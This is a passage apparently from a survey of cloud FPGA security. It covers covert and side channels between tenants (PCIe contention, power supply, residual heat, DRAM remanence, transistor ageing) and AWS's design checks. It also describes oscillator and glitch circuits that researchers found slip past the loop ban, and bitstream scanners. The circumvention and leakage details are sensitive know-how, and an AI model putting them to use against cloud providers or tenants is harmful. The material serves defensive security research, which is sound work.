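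Alibaba started with two small FPGA instances, also called F1 and F2, and launched the much larger F3 in May 2018. F3 uses a card of Alibaba Cloud's own design with two FPGAs on it, and one instance can have up to 16 chips. Alibaba advertises "FPGA virtualization" with security isolation in its documentation, but the details there are about separating the customer's logic from the shell and the server, not about sharing an FPGA between customers. Alibaba Cloud offers its FPGAs in arrangements of one, two or four.

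Alibaba Cloud's *Retired ECS instance types* lists machines with as little as one-eighth of an Nvidia P4 GPU, and the specifications of each size include the fraction. Alibaba would presumably advertise fractions of FPGAs in the same way if it sold them. The list contains no FPGA machines, so Alibaba had apparently not retired any by July 2026. A commercial price list, Cloud Mercato's *ecs.f5-c16f1.16xlarge by Alibaba Cloud*, shows a newer machine with two Agilex FPGAs in two Chinese regions.

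Smaller companies rent out FPGAs too. *Amazon Adds FPGA Instance to Public Cloud* (Feldman, 2016) mentions Nimbix, and Etim and colleagues mention VMAccel, which offers storage drives with a built-in FPGA. How these hosts allocate their chips is less well documented. A small host could in principle start sharing its chips before a large one, but there is no sign that any has.

### FPGAs that customers cannot program

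Cloud companies also use many FPGAs for their own services. Feldman reports that in 2016, Microsoft and Baidu used theirs mainly to run their own AI services. Alibaba's F3 machines serve both outside customers and other parts of Alibaba Group. According to AMD, Alibaba used F3 to run a version of the object detector YOLOv2 that looks for unwanted advertising text in images. The GPUs that previously did this work processed tens of millions of images a day. Alibaba Cloud also describes an image conversion service that uses FPGA machines in a cluster of more than 3,000 nodes.

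Users of such a service send it data, such as pictures, but the provider decides which circuits run, so users cannot load a sensor or a power-wasting circuit. The attacks on accelerators would therefore fail here even if the provider ran several services on one chip, unless one of the provider's own circuits were malicious.

Zeitouni and colleagues similarly distinguish between renting an FPGA and renting an accelerator. Tenants who rent an accelerator choose from a pool of ready-made functions and cannot load their own circuits. A provider could put several such tenants on one chip with much less risk than if each loaded their own bitstream. Some risk would remain, because ordinary benchmark circuits have caused faults in neighbouring logic, but an attacker could not adapt the circuit to the victim.

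### Research systems that share a chip

Researchers have built systems that put several tenants on one FPGA at the same time. Khawaja and colleagues' AmorphOS, which ran on both Amazon's F1 and Microsoft's Catapult, addresses a tradeoff between starting tenants quickly and using the chip efficiently. If the chip is divided into fixed slots, a new tenant's circuit can be compiled for a slot in advance and loaded in a fraction of a second, but a small circuit wastes most of its slot and a large one may not fit. Compiling all the tenants' circuits into one tightly packed design avoids this waste, but placing and routing that design can take hours.

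AmorphOS uses both methods. A new tenant starts in a fixed zone, and the system later switches to a packed design that contains all the tenants' circuits. Tenants supply their circuits in several sizes so that the system can choose a combination that fits. Compilation is slow, so the system keeps finished bitstreams for reuse. In one example on a Catapult chip, two fixed zones would hold two neural network accelerators, while the packed design holds four and doubles the throughput.

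In the best cases, sharing raised total throughput by a factor of 4 on Catapult and 23 on F1, compared with fixed slots or no sharing. The workloads included neural network inference and cryptocurrency mining. A 23-fold gain implies that a single application used only about 4% of what the F1 chip could deliver. Many real customers choose an FPGA because they have a large problem, so typical gains would probably be much smaller.

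AmorphOS controls each tenant's access to memory and to the server, and it blanks out signals meant for someone else. It has no explicit protection against side channels, and all tenants share the power supply. Khawaja and colleagues overlook this sharing when they argue that the danger is limited because tenants have exclusive use of nearly all the hardware their circuits occupy. The AmorphOS paper appeared in October 2018, the same year as the first key recoveries with on-chip power sensors.

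Other systems differ mainly in how they organise the sharing. Korolija, Roscoe and Alonso (2020) built Coyote, a shell that gives tenants operating-system services such as virtual memory. They report in *Do OS abstractions make sense on FPGAs?* that its overhead is small. OPTIMUS is a hypervisor, a program that divides hardware between virtual machines, and lets several of them use accelerators on the same FPGA. *Architecture Support for FPGA Multi-tenancy in the Cloud* (2020) proposes separate regions connected by an on-chip network that moves data at about 1 GHz.

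The economic case for sharing FPGAs is much the same for all providers. FPGAs keep growing, and the largest had reached 9 million logic cells by 2020, so a single customer is less and less likely to fill one. In the AmorphOS paper, Khawaja and colleagues predicted that providers would share FPGAs among customers because they could then serve the same customers with fewer chips.

### Why no large provider has followed

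Eight years later, that prediction has not come true. None of the providers has publicly explained why, so what follows is inference.

Amazon announced dedicated FPGAs in November 2016, before the first crash attack in 2017 and the sensor experiments of 2018, so power attacks cannot have been its original reason for giving each customer a separate FPGA. These attacks may well be a reason to keep that policy now. Crash attacks are probably the bigger worry for a provider, since a single tenant could cut off all the others.

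Revenue may matter more. The Agilex machine on Cloud Mercato's list costs $3.25 an hour, or about $1.63 for each FPGA with its share of the server. Suppose three customers each need 30% of a chip. If each rents a whole one, the provider earns $4.88 an hour. If they share one chip and pay in proportion to the area they use, the provider earns $1.46 and frees two chips. Sharing is more profitable only if the provider can rent the freed chips to others or if lower prices attract many new customers. Microsoft's decision to leave the market suggests that demand for rented FPGAs is weak enough to make this risky.

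Sharing an FPGA among several tenants also raises practical problems. A server can pause a program, copy its memory and continue it on another machine. But a circuit's state is spread over flip-flops and memory blocks across the whole FPGA, and there is no general way to save and move it. Microsoft's NP machines do not support moving a customer's running workload to another server. A provider that put several tenants on each chip would find it hard to rearrange them as customers came and went, or to empty a chip for maintenance.

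Tenants would also want to keep their bitstreams secret from one another. *Cryptographically Secure Multi-Tenant Provisioning of FPGAs* (2018) points out that manufacturers designed FPGAs, including their bitstream protection, for a single user. The paper proposes a workaround, but a provider would have to build and maintain it.

Etim and colleagues write that cloud providers are exploring shared models, without naming one. There is little public evidence for this. In 2025 Amazon added a smaller rental machine with a single F2 chip, which lowers the entry price but does not put two customers on the same fabric.

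### Circuits bought from other companies

An attacker's circuit can already share a chip with a victim's in another way, through circuit blocks (IP cores) that FPGA designers often license from other companies. AWS pointed out in 2016 that F1 customers could use third-party libraries of such blocks. If a customer adds one to their own design, two parties' circuits run on the same power supply, even though only the customer rents the FPGA.

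The supplier of a purchased block could be the attacker. Moini and colleagues raised the possibility of a hidden sensor in such a block. It could share a clock with the victim's logic and might receive a signal when the computation starts, which would give it advantages over a sensor in a neighbouring tenant's region. Getting the readings out is harder, because the supplier has no access to the rented machine. The supplier would have to hide the readings in the block's normal output or also provide the software that runs on the server. The cloud provider's design checks would still apply, since they cover the finished design, not just the customer's own part.

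The customer could also be the attacker. A company that sells a neural network accelerator as an encrypted block wants to hide the accelerator's structure and perhaps its weights. Etim and colleagues cite work that used side channels to recover the data flow and scheduling of encrypted accelerator blocks. A customer who places a sensor next to such a block can choose its inputs and run it whenever and as often as they like. An attacker on a shared cloud FPGA would find these conditions the hardest to obtain, and they would help most with stealing weights.

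AWS has let customers sell finished FPGA images through a marketplace since 2016, and partners offer ready-made accelerators for F2. Such an image occupies the whole FPGA, so the buyer cannot add a sensor beside it. A dishonest seller would not need a sensor, because the seller's circuit handles the buyer's data directly.

Alibaba's marketplace goes further in protecting the seller. Buyers can load a design without seeing its circuit files, through a system that Alibaba developed with Xilinx. Alibaba says this makes the designs impossible to pirate. The system may prevent buyers from copying the files, but it would not stop them from measuring a design's power use if the marketplace allowed other logic on the same chip.

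## Leakage between separate FPGAs and between successive customers

The attacks described so far stop working when every customer rents a whole FPGA. But customers may still share a server, and they use the same chips one after another. Researchers have found leaks through a server's power supply and data bus, and through the heat, memory contents and wear that one customer leaves behind for the next. None of these experiments recovered a neural network's weights, but one revealed when a neighbour's network was running. On an academic testbed, a later user could read back a recognisable photograph.

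Many of these leaks are covert channels, in which a sender deliberately passes information to a receiver by a route not intended for communication. In side-channel attacks, such as those on AES keys and handwritten digits, the victim does not cooperate. A covert channel is useful to a sender who can read a secret but has no normal way to get it out. For example, the supplier of a malicious circuit block hidden in a customer's accelerator could use it to read the weights and signal them to an accomplice who rents a nearby FPGA.

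### Boards on one power supply

A server's power supply unit provides 12 volts, and a regulator on each FPGA board lowers this to about 1 volt for the chip. *C3APSULe* (Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer, 2020) tested whether one board could signal to another through the power supply unit. The tests used four development boards, two with Artix 7 and two with Kintex 7 chips, placed side by side outside the computer.

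The sending board switches 10,000 or more ring oscillators on and off. On a Kintex board, switching all of them on lowered the 12-volt line by 18 millivolts. An ordinary oscillator sensor on another board cannot detect this drop, because the regulator there holds the chip's own voltage steady. The sensor's count stayed about the same even when the researchers varied the supply from 11.5 to 12.5 volts.

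They solved this by putting the receiver's regulator under load. The receiver counts oscillations with a group of extra oscillators switched off, then again with the group on. The extra load lowers the count, and the size of the drop depends slightly on the incoming voltage. To send a 1, the sender draws power in the first half of the transmission and idles in the second, and to send a 0 it does the reverse. If the count drops by 5,210 in the first half and 5,200 in the second, the receiver reads a 1. In one experiment, the receiver read over 98% of the bits correctly, compared with 53% without the extra load.

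Artix boards received 6.1 bits per second and Kintex boards about 0.1. Between 79% and 100% of the bits were correct, depending on the pair of boards and the power supply unit. At these rates, a 256-bit key would take 42 seconds to reach an Artix board and 45 minutes to reach a Kintex. The channel worked with the boards on the same power cable or on different outputs of the power supply unit, but was most accurate on the same cable. It also worked with both Kintex boards inside a computer case.

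A processor or graphics card can also be the sender. When Giechaskiel and colleagues ran heavy loads on one in a timed pattern, the FPGA boards received 70% to 100% of the bits correctly. An FPGA can therefore detect heavy work elsewhere in the server. But even the faster boards took about 0.16 seconds per bit, far too long to follow the layers of a small network. A receiver might detect when a neighbour's accelerator starts or stops, but the group did not test this.

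Attacks that steal secrets without the victim's cooperation have worked over a shorter distance, between chips on the same board, where fewer components smooth the signal. *Remote Inter-chip Power Analysis Side-channel Attacks at Board-level* describes successful attacks from an FPGA on RSA and AES circuits in another chip. This could matter for cards with two FPGAs, such as Alibaba's F3, if the two chips were ever assigned to different customers.

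### Traffic on the PCIe bus

The power supply experiments took place in a laboratory. In 2022, Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer built a much faster channel on Amazon's F1 servers (*Cross-VM Covert- and Side-Channel Attacks in Cloud FPGAs*). Their measurements suggest that each server's eight FPGAs form two groups of four, with each group sharing PCIe connections to one processor. If one customer floods these connections with data, transfers by the other customers in the group slow down.

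The receiver constantly sends data to its own FPGA and measures the speed. The sender floods the bus to send a 1, which cuts the receiver's speed from over 3,000 megabytes per second to under 1,000, and stays idle to send a 0. With Amazon's version of Linux at both ends, the channel carried 20,000 bits per second with 99% accuracy, compared with 2,000 bits per second and 97% accuracy with CentOS, another version of Linux. Neither side needs a suspicious circuit, and the experiment used one of Amazon's example designs.

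The sender and receiver first have to be in the same group of four. The researchers typically rented five instances for each side, sent a 128-bit test message from one side and checked whether any instance on the other side received at least 80% of it. Getting instances into the same group was not difficult. In one test, three of five newly started instances shared a group with the instance monitoring for them.

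The same measurement works as a side channel. The researchers ran DeepField, a commercial product from Amazon's marketplace that uses neural networks to increase video resolution, as the victim. An instance in the same group measured its own transfer speed every 20 milliseconds. The speed dropped slightly while DeepField was working, which showed when each conversion started and ended.

The conversion time also depended on the video's resolution and frame rate. A video at 30 frames per second took about twice as long to convert as the same video at 15. The researchers conclude that an attacker could deduce these properties, but their test videos were otherwise identical. An attacker who didn't know the video's length could not tell a doubled frame rate from a doubled length. The traces revealed nothing about what the videos showed or about the network's weights.

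A new neighbour is easier to detect than a running neural network. The observer's transfer speed fell from 1,600 to 600 megabytes per second while Amazon prepared an instance in the same group, before the new customer could log in. *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (2023) uses PCIe contention to infer which workload a neighbour is running. That could help an attacker choose a victim for other attacks, many of which assume the attacker already knows the victim's circuit.

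An attacker can also flood the bus to slow others down. Flooding made DeepField's conversions take 33% longer and cut a neighbour's download speed from 233 to 100 megabytes per second. It also improved the measurement by making the gaps between five successive conversions visible.

A customer can avoid these neighbours by renting all eight FPGAs in a server. A provider could instead give each customer a fixed share of the bus, though this would leave some capacity unused. These results are for F1, and F2 servers may connect their FPGAs differently.

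### Warmth left in the chip

Two customers can communicate even if they never use the data centre at the same time. In *Temporal Thermal Covert Channels in Cloud FPGAs* (Tian and Szefer, 2019), the first customer heats a chip and the next one measures its temperature. The experiment ran on Microsoft's Catapult servers at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which researchers can use remotely.

The first user sends a 1 by running a large array of ring oscillators until the chip is hot, and a 0 by leaving the chip cool. The second user loads a single ring oscillator and counts its oscillations. Gates are slower when warm, so a low count means 1. The largest array took up 24% of the chip's logic and needed four minutes to reach a steady temperature. The chip then took about three minutes to cool.

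In tests on eight FPGAs, every bit arrived correctly if the chip was idle for no more than two minutes between users. After about 160 seconds, the error rate approached 30%. Errors happen because a hot chip cools too far and looks like a 0, whereas a cool chip does not warm up by itself. If a share e of the 1s arrives as 0s, each chip carries

H(½ + e/2) − ½·H(e) bits, with H(x) = −x·log₂x − (1−x)·log₂(1−x)

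This is 1 bit without errors and about half a bit at a 30% error rate, so error correction can extend the time window to nearly three minutes.

Tian and Szefer also tried heating separate regions of a chip to send several bits, but the heat spread too quickly, so more bits require more chips. They estimate that sending a 128-bit key through 128 FPGAs, with two idle minutes between users, would take 6.6 minutes and cost $23 at Amazon's 2018 prices. They did not test this on Amazon's servers.

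How much data each covert channel could leak from a neural network depends mainly on the channel's speed. As an example, the table gives the time each channel would need to send the 50,176 first-layer weights of the digit network discussed earlier, if each weight were a single bit. The times exclude error correction.

| Channel | Where tested | Bits per second | Time to send the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
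| PCIe, Amazon Linux | Amazon F1 | 20,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| PCIe, CentOS | Amazon F1 | 2,000 | 25 seconds |
| Power supply, Artix receiver | Laboratory | 6.1 | 2.3 hours |
| Power supply, Kintex receiver | Laboratory | 0.1 | 6 days |
| Heat, one chip, two idle minutes | Catapult servers | 0.0025 | 230 days |

At 20,000 bits per second, the PCIe channel could send the 23 million weights of ResNet-50, at 8 bits each, in about 2.6 hours. That is fast enough for a malicious circuit block to send out a network's weights, though none of these experiments did so.

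Without a cooperating sender, a customer can learn very little from heat. A warm chip might show that the previous customer had used it heavily, but not what that customer had computed. To prevent this leakage, Tian and Szefer recommend leaving each chip idle for about ten minutes between customers, which at the price they used would cost the provider 28 cents in lost rent. The provider could also heat or cool every chip to a fixed temperature.

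Other hardware that customers use one after another can also carry covert messages. In *Covert-channels in FPGA-enabled SmartSSDs*, Trochatos, Etim and Szefer (2025) built two such channels for storage drives that have a built-in FPGA and serve one user at a time. They report accuracy close to 100% for their best channels.

### Pictures left in memory

FPGA boards usually have gigabytes of DRAM, where an accelerator can keep its input images and any weights that do not fit on the chip. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so a controller has to refresh it constantly. On some boards, the controller is a circuit on the FPGA, so the provider removes it when wiping the FPGA. The refreshing then stops, but the data fades only gradually.

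Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues (2024), in *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms*, measured how much data survives between users on the Open Cloud Testbed, a research cloud with Alveo U280 cards. They wrote 4 gigabytes of data to a card's memory and logged out. The next user could log in to the same card after about 17 minutes, when 86% of the bits were still correct. A photograph of 3,344×5,016 pixels was purplish and somewhat distorted but easy to recognise.

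Such errors do little harm to images, where each pixel matters little, but would do more harm to weights. If the errors were independent, all the bits of an 8-bit weight would be correct with a probability of 0.86⁸, or about 30%. An attacker could do better by testing the card beforehand, since mostly the same memory cells fail each time. The group did not try to recover a network.

Other research has apparently come closer. According to Electronics For You's *When FPGAs Meet the Cloud*, researchers recovered identifiable image contents and references to a ResNet-50 model. Such references could reveal which network the previous user ran, but the article does not say that they recovered its weights. The researchers also recovered leftover data from a public FPGA testbed about 20 minutes after logout. In another test, they recovered an AES key from memory inside an FPGA after the victim's circuit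 had finished.

Erasing the memory between users prevents this, and Zhang and colleagues note that Amazon does so on F1. But the standard software for running AMD's FPGA cards leaves the task to the user, and the descriptions of several research systems for sharing FPGAs do not mention it. On a shared chip, the problem would be worse because the controller keeps refreshing the memory for the remaining tenants, so a new tenant given a departed tenant's memory could read all of it without errors.

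### How a stored value ages a wire

Amazon has stated that it scrubs "FPGA state on termination of an F1 instance" (quoted in Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, *Pentimento*, 2023). Scrubbing resets stored data and configuration, but it cannot undo physical changes in the transistors. Drewes and colleagues showed that these changes can reveal what a wire carried before the chip was wiped.

A transistor that stays switched on for a long time becomes slightly slower, because electric charge builds up in the insulating layer beneath its control electrode. This effect, called bias temperature instability, happens faster at higher voltages and temperatures. The transistor partly recovers once it switches off.

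A long wire on an FPGA passes through many transistors of two types. One type conducts when its input is 0 and the other when its input is 1, so a wire that stays at one value for days wears one type more than the other. A wire that has held a 1 becomes slower at passing a change from 1 to 0, and a wire that has held a 0 becomes slower at passing a change from 0 to 1. Drewes and colleagues therefore measured the difference

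Δ = t_fall − t_rise

where t_fall is the time a change from 1 to 0 takes to travel along the wire, and t_rise the time for a change from 0 to 1. Δ increases while the wire holds a 1 and decreases while it holds a 0. A change in temperature slows both kinds of signal, so subtracting one time from the other removes much of its effect.

They measured these times with a TDC, with the wire under test in front of the carry chain. In each experiment, they held 64 wires at random values for 200 hours. They first did this on a new ZCU102 board in an oven at 60 °C, then on an F1 server. The table shows how much Δ changed, in picoseconds.

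| Delay of the wire | New board | Amazon F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1–2 | 0–0.2 |
| 2,000 | 2–3 | 0–0.4 |
| 5,000 | 5–6 | 0–1 |
| 10,000 | 10–11 | 0–2 |

The changes on F1 were at least five times smaller, probably because the chips had already aged in use. They were also smaller than one tap of the sensor (2.8 picoseconds), so the group had to average many readings. Even so, wires that had held a 1 and wires that had held a 0 drifted in opposite directions.

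In that F1 experiment, the attacker measured the wires before and during the 200 hours. Someone who rents a ready-made design from Amazon's marketplace could do this to find the constants the seller built into it. An attacker who wants a previous customer's data can only start measuring after the customer has left. The group tested this case by holding random values on the wires of an F1 chip for 200 hours without measuring them. The attacker then set every wire to 0 and measured once an hour for 25 hours. Δ fell on wires that had held a 1, as the transistors recovered, and changed much less on the other wires.

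The 2023 paper shows these trends in graphs but does not give the percentage of bits an attacker would get right. In the peer-reviewed version, *Pentimento* (2024), Drewes, Weng and colleagues attacked an AES accelerator on F1 in both situations and reported recovering the key in one. This is stronger evidence because the wires belonged to a working circuit.

### Could ageing reveal a network's weights?

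Drewes and colleagues name machine learning weights as a possible target, but their experiments recovered only random values and key bits. The method cannot recover a network's inputs, because they change with every picture and never stay on a wire long enough to leave a mark. Weights stay the same for much longer, but many accelerators send different weights over the same wires in turn. In a folded layer, for example, no single weight would leave a clear mark. A fully parallel layer could keep each weight in one place, but the design software may then merge a constant weight into the surrounding logic, leaving no separate wire to carry it.

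The attacker also has to know which wires held the weights. Drewes and colleagues point out that FINN, the open-source accelerator tool, offers ready-made bitstreams with their source code, so anyone can work out the layout. This would help an attacker only if the victim loaded private weights into a public design, since the weights that come with the design are presumably public.

The number of weights also makes a neural network a much harder target than an encryption key of 128 or 256 bits. Measuring 64 wires took up to 52 seconds on F1. At that rate, measuring all 50,176 weights in the digit network's first layer once would take about 11 hours, if each weight had its own wire. An attacker could fit more sensors on the chip to speed this up, but the signal fades during the measurements. On the new board, wires that had held a 1 returned to their original state within 30 to 50 hours.

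An attacker who wants a previous customer's data has to get the same chip. Drewes and colleagues suggest renting every available FPGA in a region just before the victim leaves, so that the victim's chip is the next one to become free. They often reached the limit of available F1 instances, which suggests that an attacker might need to rent only a few. An attacker could also recognise a chip by its manufacturing variations. Cloud providers try to prevent this by restricting access to identifying information, but *PhasePrint* (2025) describes a way to fingerprint individual cloud FPGAs using timing faults.

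An attacker can also sabotage an FPGA by ageing it. The Chaos Computer Club conference talk *how to render cloud fpgas useless* reports that several days of deliberate stress made a few wires up to 70% slower. A provider could not safely rent out such a chip, because the next customer's circuit might suffer timing faults.

### Resting the chip or changing the data

A provider can reduce the ageing signal by keeping a returned chip out of service, but this takes far longer than letting it cool. Drewes and colleagues suggest days, weeks or more. At the 2018 price of $1.65 an hour, a rest of 50 hours would cost about $80 in lost rent. In the laboratory, wires that had held a 0 needed more than 200 hours to recover, and a rest that long would cost at least $330. A provider with many idle FPGAs would lose less, since it could rest chips that no customer wanted.

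Customers can protect themselves more cheaply by not leaving a secret unchanged on the same wires. An accelerator could alternate every hour between storing its weights normally and storing them inverted, so that both types of transistor age about equally. The circuit would need extra logic to convert the inverted weights back before using them. Customers can also keep sensitive wires short, occasionally move their work to another FPGA, or erase their design and keep paying for the chip while it recovers.

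## Amazon's ban on combinational loops and later bitstream scanners

Customers can avoid leaving secrets on a chip, but they depend on the provider to keep attackers' circuits off it. AWS checks every customer's design and rejects any that contains a combinational loop, meaning logic that feeds back into itself with no storage element in the path. This blocks ordinary ring oscillators, which are the simplest voltage sensors and the simplest power-wasting circuits. TDCs still pass because they have no loop, and researchers have found several oscillators that pass too. Researchers have also built scanners that look for a wider range of suspicious circuits.

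### From design checkpoint to bitstream

An F2 customer compiles a circuit into a design checkpoint, a file that describes the logic, its position on the chip and its wiring. According to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*, the customer uploads this file and asks AWS to make an FPGA image from it, which can take hours. AWS combines the customer's logic with its own shell and generates the bitstream. The customer receives only an identifier, which is enough to load the image onto a rented FPGA.

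F1 worked the same way, and its customers could not load their own bitstreams. According to *AWS AFI generated by F1 instance*, an answer on Amazon's AWS re:Post support forum, the company does not give the bitstreams to anyone, including the customers who designed the circuits.

This arrangement protects against short circuits. Some configuration bit settings connect two outputs to the same wire, and if one output is 1 and the other 0, current flows directly between them. *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) reports a current of a few milliamperes per short circuit. At 3 milliamperes each, 200,000 of them would draw 600 amperes. The official design software does not produce such settings, so an attacker would have to alter the bitstream itself. La and colleagues tested F1's protections with Amazon's permission and could not bypass this one.

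Before generating the bitstream, AWS checks that the file is intact, that the wiring is complete and that the customer has not changed the shell. It also runs design-rule checks (DRCs), the chip manufacturer's automatic tests for forbidden structures. On F2, AWS bars customers from using 15 of the chip's built-in blocks, including those that hold its serial number, monitor its voltage and temperature, and let a circuit reconfigure the chip. AWS says it does this for platform stability and reliable operation.

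Even without the serial number, La and colleagues recognised F1 chips by comparing the speeds of 60 oscillators on each of a chip's three dies. When they measured one chip at 7 watts and again at 67 watts, the two sets of speeds were 94% correlated.

### The rule against loops

To find loops, software treats each look-up table in the circuit as a point and each wire as an arrow from the table that drives it to the table that receives it. Paths end at flip-flops, because a signal has to wait there for the next clock edge. If table A drives B, B drives C and C drives A, the software reports a combinational loop. The same ring with a flip-flop between C and A is harmless, because its value can change only once per clock cycle, as in a counter.

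In March 2019, a customer asked on the AWS forum whether there was any way around the check, because a circuit block they wanted to use contained ring oscillators (Prigish, 2019). An AWS employee confirmed the rule, replying, "We prohibit combinatorial loops."

In *Combinatorial Loop*, another thread on the forum, the customer DjordjeM had a design that connected look-up tables in different ways depending on the value in a register. None of the values the design used would close a loop, but the software still reported one. An AWS employee gave two reasons for not allowing an exception. The software only detects that a path exists, not how the design will use it. A stray particle could also flip a bit in the register and close the loop. The employee suggested adding a register to break the loop, and the customer agreed to change the design.

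Both reasons concern reliability, and neither employee mentioned power attacks. La and colleagues write that the manufacturer created its checks mainly to find design errors rather than malicious circuits. The rule's protection against attackers may therefore be a side effect.

F2 enforces the rule too, although AWS's *F2 Developer Kit Errata* does not mention loops. AWS states in its description of the command for creating images that it generates no image for a design that contains a combinational loop. The customer gets an error code and can read the details in a log.

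### Limits on power

AWS also limits how much power a customer's circuit may draw. AWS's build scripts for F1 compared a design's estimated power with its budget. La and colleagues found that exceeding this budget produced a report but did not stop AWS from creating the image.

The power estimate is unreliable for malicious circuits anyway, because it depends on an assumed switching rate. The default setting in the manufacturer's estimator is that a signal changes in 12.5% of clock cycles, which is about 31 million times a second with a 250 MHz clock. A ring oscillator that changes 3 billion times a second would draw almost 100 times as much dynamic power as estimated for the same wire.

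A second limit applies while the circuit runs. On F1, La and colleagues received a warning at 85 watts, and the shell stopped the customer's clocks at about 105 watts. F2 has a similar safeguard that disables the input clocks of any design drawing more power than the server can reliably supply, according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools*. AWS does not state the limit there, and it lists its guide to preventing such violations as "coming soon".

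Stopping the clocks works well on a non-malicious design that is too large or too fast, because clocked logic stops switching. Self-oscillating circuits can keep switching because they do not need a clock from the shell. La and colleagues ran one on F1 whose power rose slowly past the 105-watt limit, and their connection to the machine froze at about 134 watts. When they suddenly started a much larger load, the machine crashed, and they could not access the crashed FPGA again for at least about 52 minutes.

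### Oscillators that pass the check

The design software has more than 5,000 rules that can block a bitstream, but La and colleagues found only three that check for combinational loops. Two cover loops made of look-up tables. The manufacturer describes the third as covering any combinational loop, but it missed several of the group's designs.

One of the missed designs has a latch in its loop. A latch is a storage element that holds its value when closed and passes its input to its output when open. If a check treats every latch as the end of a path, it finds no loop. But a latch that always stays open acts as a wire with some delay, so the signal keeps going round and the circuit oscillates. The loop is technically not combinational because it contains a storage element, but that element never stores anything. The check also missed loops through carry chains, arithmetic blocks and some multiplexers.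 *Hacking the Fabric* cites other oscillators built with flip-flops, and a separate study that got AWS to generate bitstreams for oscillators without combinational loops.

La and colleagues estimated how much power such circuits could draw by testing each one on about a tenth of a data-centre FPGA and scaling up the result. The estimates were 980 watts for loops through latches and 25 watts for loops through arithmetic blocks. No FPGA card could supply the higher amounts of power for long, so the estimates are best used to rank the circuits by danger.

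The highest estimate, 2,721 watts, was for a circuit that multiplies glitches. A glitch is a brief, unwanted change in a gate's output while its inputs are settling. An exclusive-or gate flips its output whenever one of its inputs flips. Six simultaneous flips would leave the output unchanged, but if six inputs flip one after another, the output changes six times, ending at its original value, and each change draws current. Glitches also occur in circuits without loops. Two other circuits on La and colleagues' list, both glitch generators, were estimated at 519 and 1,141 watts.

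La and colleagues tested their attacks on F1 and expected them to work at Alibaba, Huawei and Nimbix too, because these companies used the same chip and the same manufacturer's checks. AWS scheduled F1 for retirement on 20 December 2025, and it is unclear how F2 would treat the same circuits. AWS's example of a rejected design is a loop of two look-up tables, the simplest case.

The ban on combinational loops does even less against sensors. The carry chain in a time-to-digital converter (TDC) looks like part of an adder, and a provider could hardly ban adders. Researchers recovered AES keys and handwritten digits on F1 using TDCs in designs that AWS had accepted.

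### FPGADefender

In 2020, La and other colleagues introduced FPGADefender, an open-source scanner that works somewhat like antivirus software. It reconstructs the circuit from the bitstream and searches for known signs of malicious designs. The 2021 version can also read a design checkpoint, so a provider could add it to existing checks. It looks for six things:

- feedback loops, including those through latches, carry chains, arithmetic blocks and multiplexers
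- single signals that drive an unusually large number of inputs, as the on-off signal of a power-wasting circuit does
- connections to forbidden parts of the chip, such as the shell
- wires that run close enough to another circuit's wires to pick up their signals
- short circuits
- logic that could produce many glitches

Each check gives a score, and the provider sets the highest score it will accept. This threshold matters because some of these signs also occur in harmless designs, such as a reset signal, which can drive thousands of flip-flops.

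The first version was too slow for data-centre chips. La and colleagues rewrote it in a faster programming language with better algorithms and compared the two versions on three designs:

| Design | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| One ring oscillator on a nearly empty F1 chip | 15 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Medium-sized design, about a third of the chip | 2 hours 37 minutes | 44 seconds |
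| Large design that fills the chip | Unfinished after 30 hours | 90 seconds |

Since AWS can take hours to create an image, another 90 seconds would make little difference. The group also published extra rules for the manufacturer's software, and these rules detected every oscillator the group had tested on AWS.

Its accuracy is harder to judge because the 2021 paper does not report how many malicious designs FPGADefender finds in a large collection, or how many harmless ones it flags. A provider would need to know the number of false alarms before using the scanner to reject customers' work automatically. La and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner needs continuous maintenance to cover new attacks and avoid rejecting harmless designs.

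The FPGADefender paper also claims that the scanner prevents virtually all the side-channel attacks demonstrated at the time, on the grounds that nearly all of them used oscillators. This seems too strong. FPGADefender is much better suited to stopping circuits that waste power than circuits that measure it. *An Inside Job* had already recovered an AES key with a TDC in 2018, and none of the scanner's six checks looks for a delay line.

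### Detectors trained on raw bitstreams

Some researchers detect malicious circuits by training a classifier on examples instead of writing rules. *Hacking the Fabric* describes one detector that converts each bitstream into an image and uses an image classifier to look for ring oscillators. Another detector also identifies the type of malicious circuit. Neither has to reconstruct the wiring first, a slow step that requires knowing the manufacturer's file format.

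Stahle-Smith (2025), in *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems*, used simpler features. The detector counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in the file. If a file of L bytes contains the value j a total of n times, then

v_j = n/L

A file with the bytes 0, 0, 0, 7 would give v₀ = 0.75 and v₇ = 0.25. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then sorts the files into benign, malicious and empty designs.

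A larger detector called BLADEI followed in May 2026. In *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026) added measures such as the variance of the byte values and how often neighbouring bytes differ, as well as a neural network that examines a stretch of 4,096 bytes. Both detectors ran on the processor of a PYNQ-Z1 board.

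| | Stahle-Smith | Stahle-Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bitstreams in the dataset | 122 | 1,383 |
| Original designs | AES circuits and serial ports | 23 designs of seven kinds |
| Malicious bitstreams detected | 97.14% | 127 of 134, or 94.8% |
| False alarms | 0.8% | Not reported, but about 13% |
| Time per bitstream | 3.35 seconds | 16.4 seconds |

The 13% is an estimate from the other results. The researchers report an F1 score of 0.91, averaged over benign and malicious files. (The name has nothing to do with Amazon's F1.) For malicious files, the score is

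F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of malicious files detected, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. A fifth of the dataset, or about 277 files, served as the test set, so about 143 of these were benign. With 127 detected and 7 missed, a score of 0.91 implies about 18 false alarms, or roughly one benign file in eight.

The smaller study's results look better but come from very few files. If the percentages are averages over the study's five classes, a single mistake in a test set of about 31 files would produce both. A test that small cannot rule out a much higher false alarm rate.

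False alarms matter because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 honest designs and 10 malicious ones. With the rates estimated for BLADEI, the provider would flag 9 or 10 of the malicious designs along with about 1,300 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged designs would be malicious. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.8%, 80 of the roughly 90 flagged designs would be honest. The provider would have to examine every flagged design by hand or turn away paying customers.

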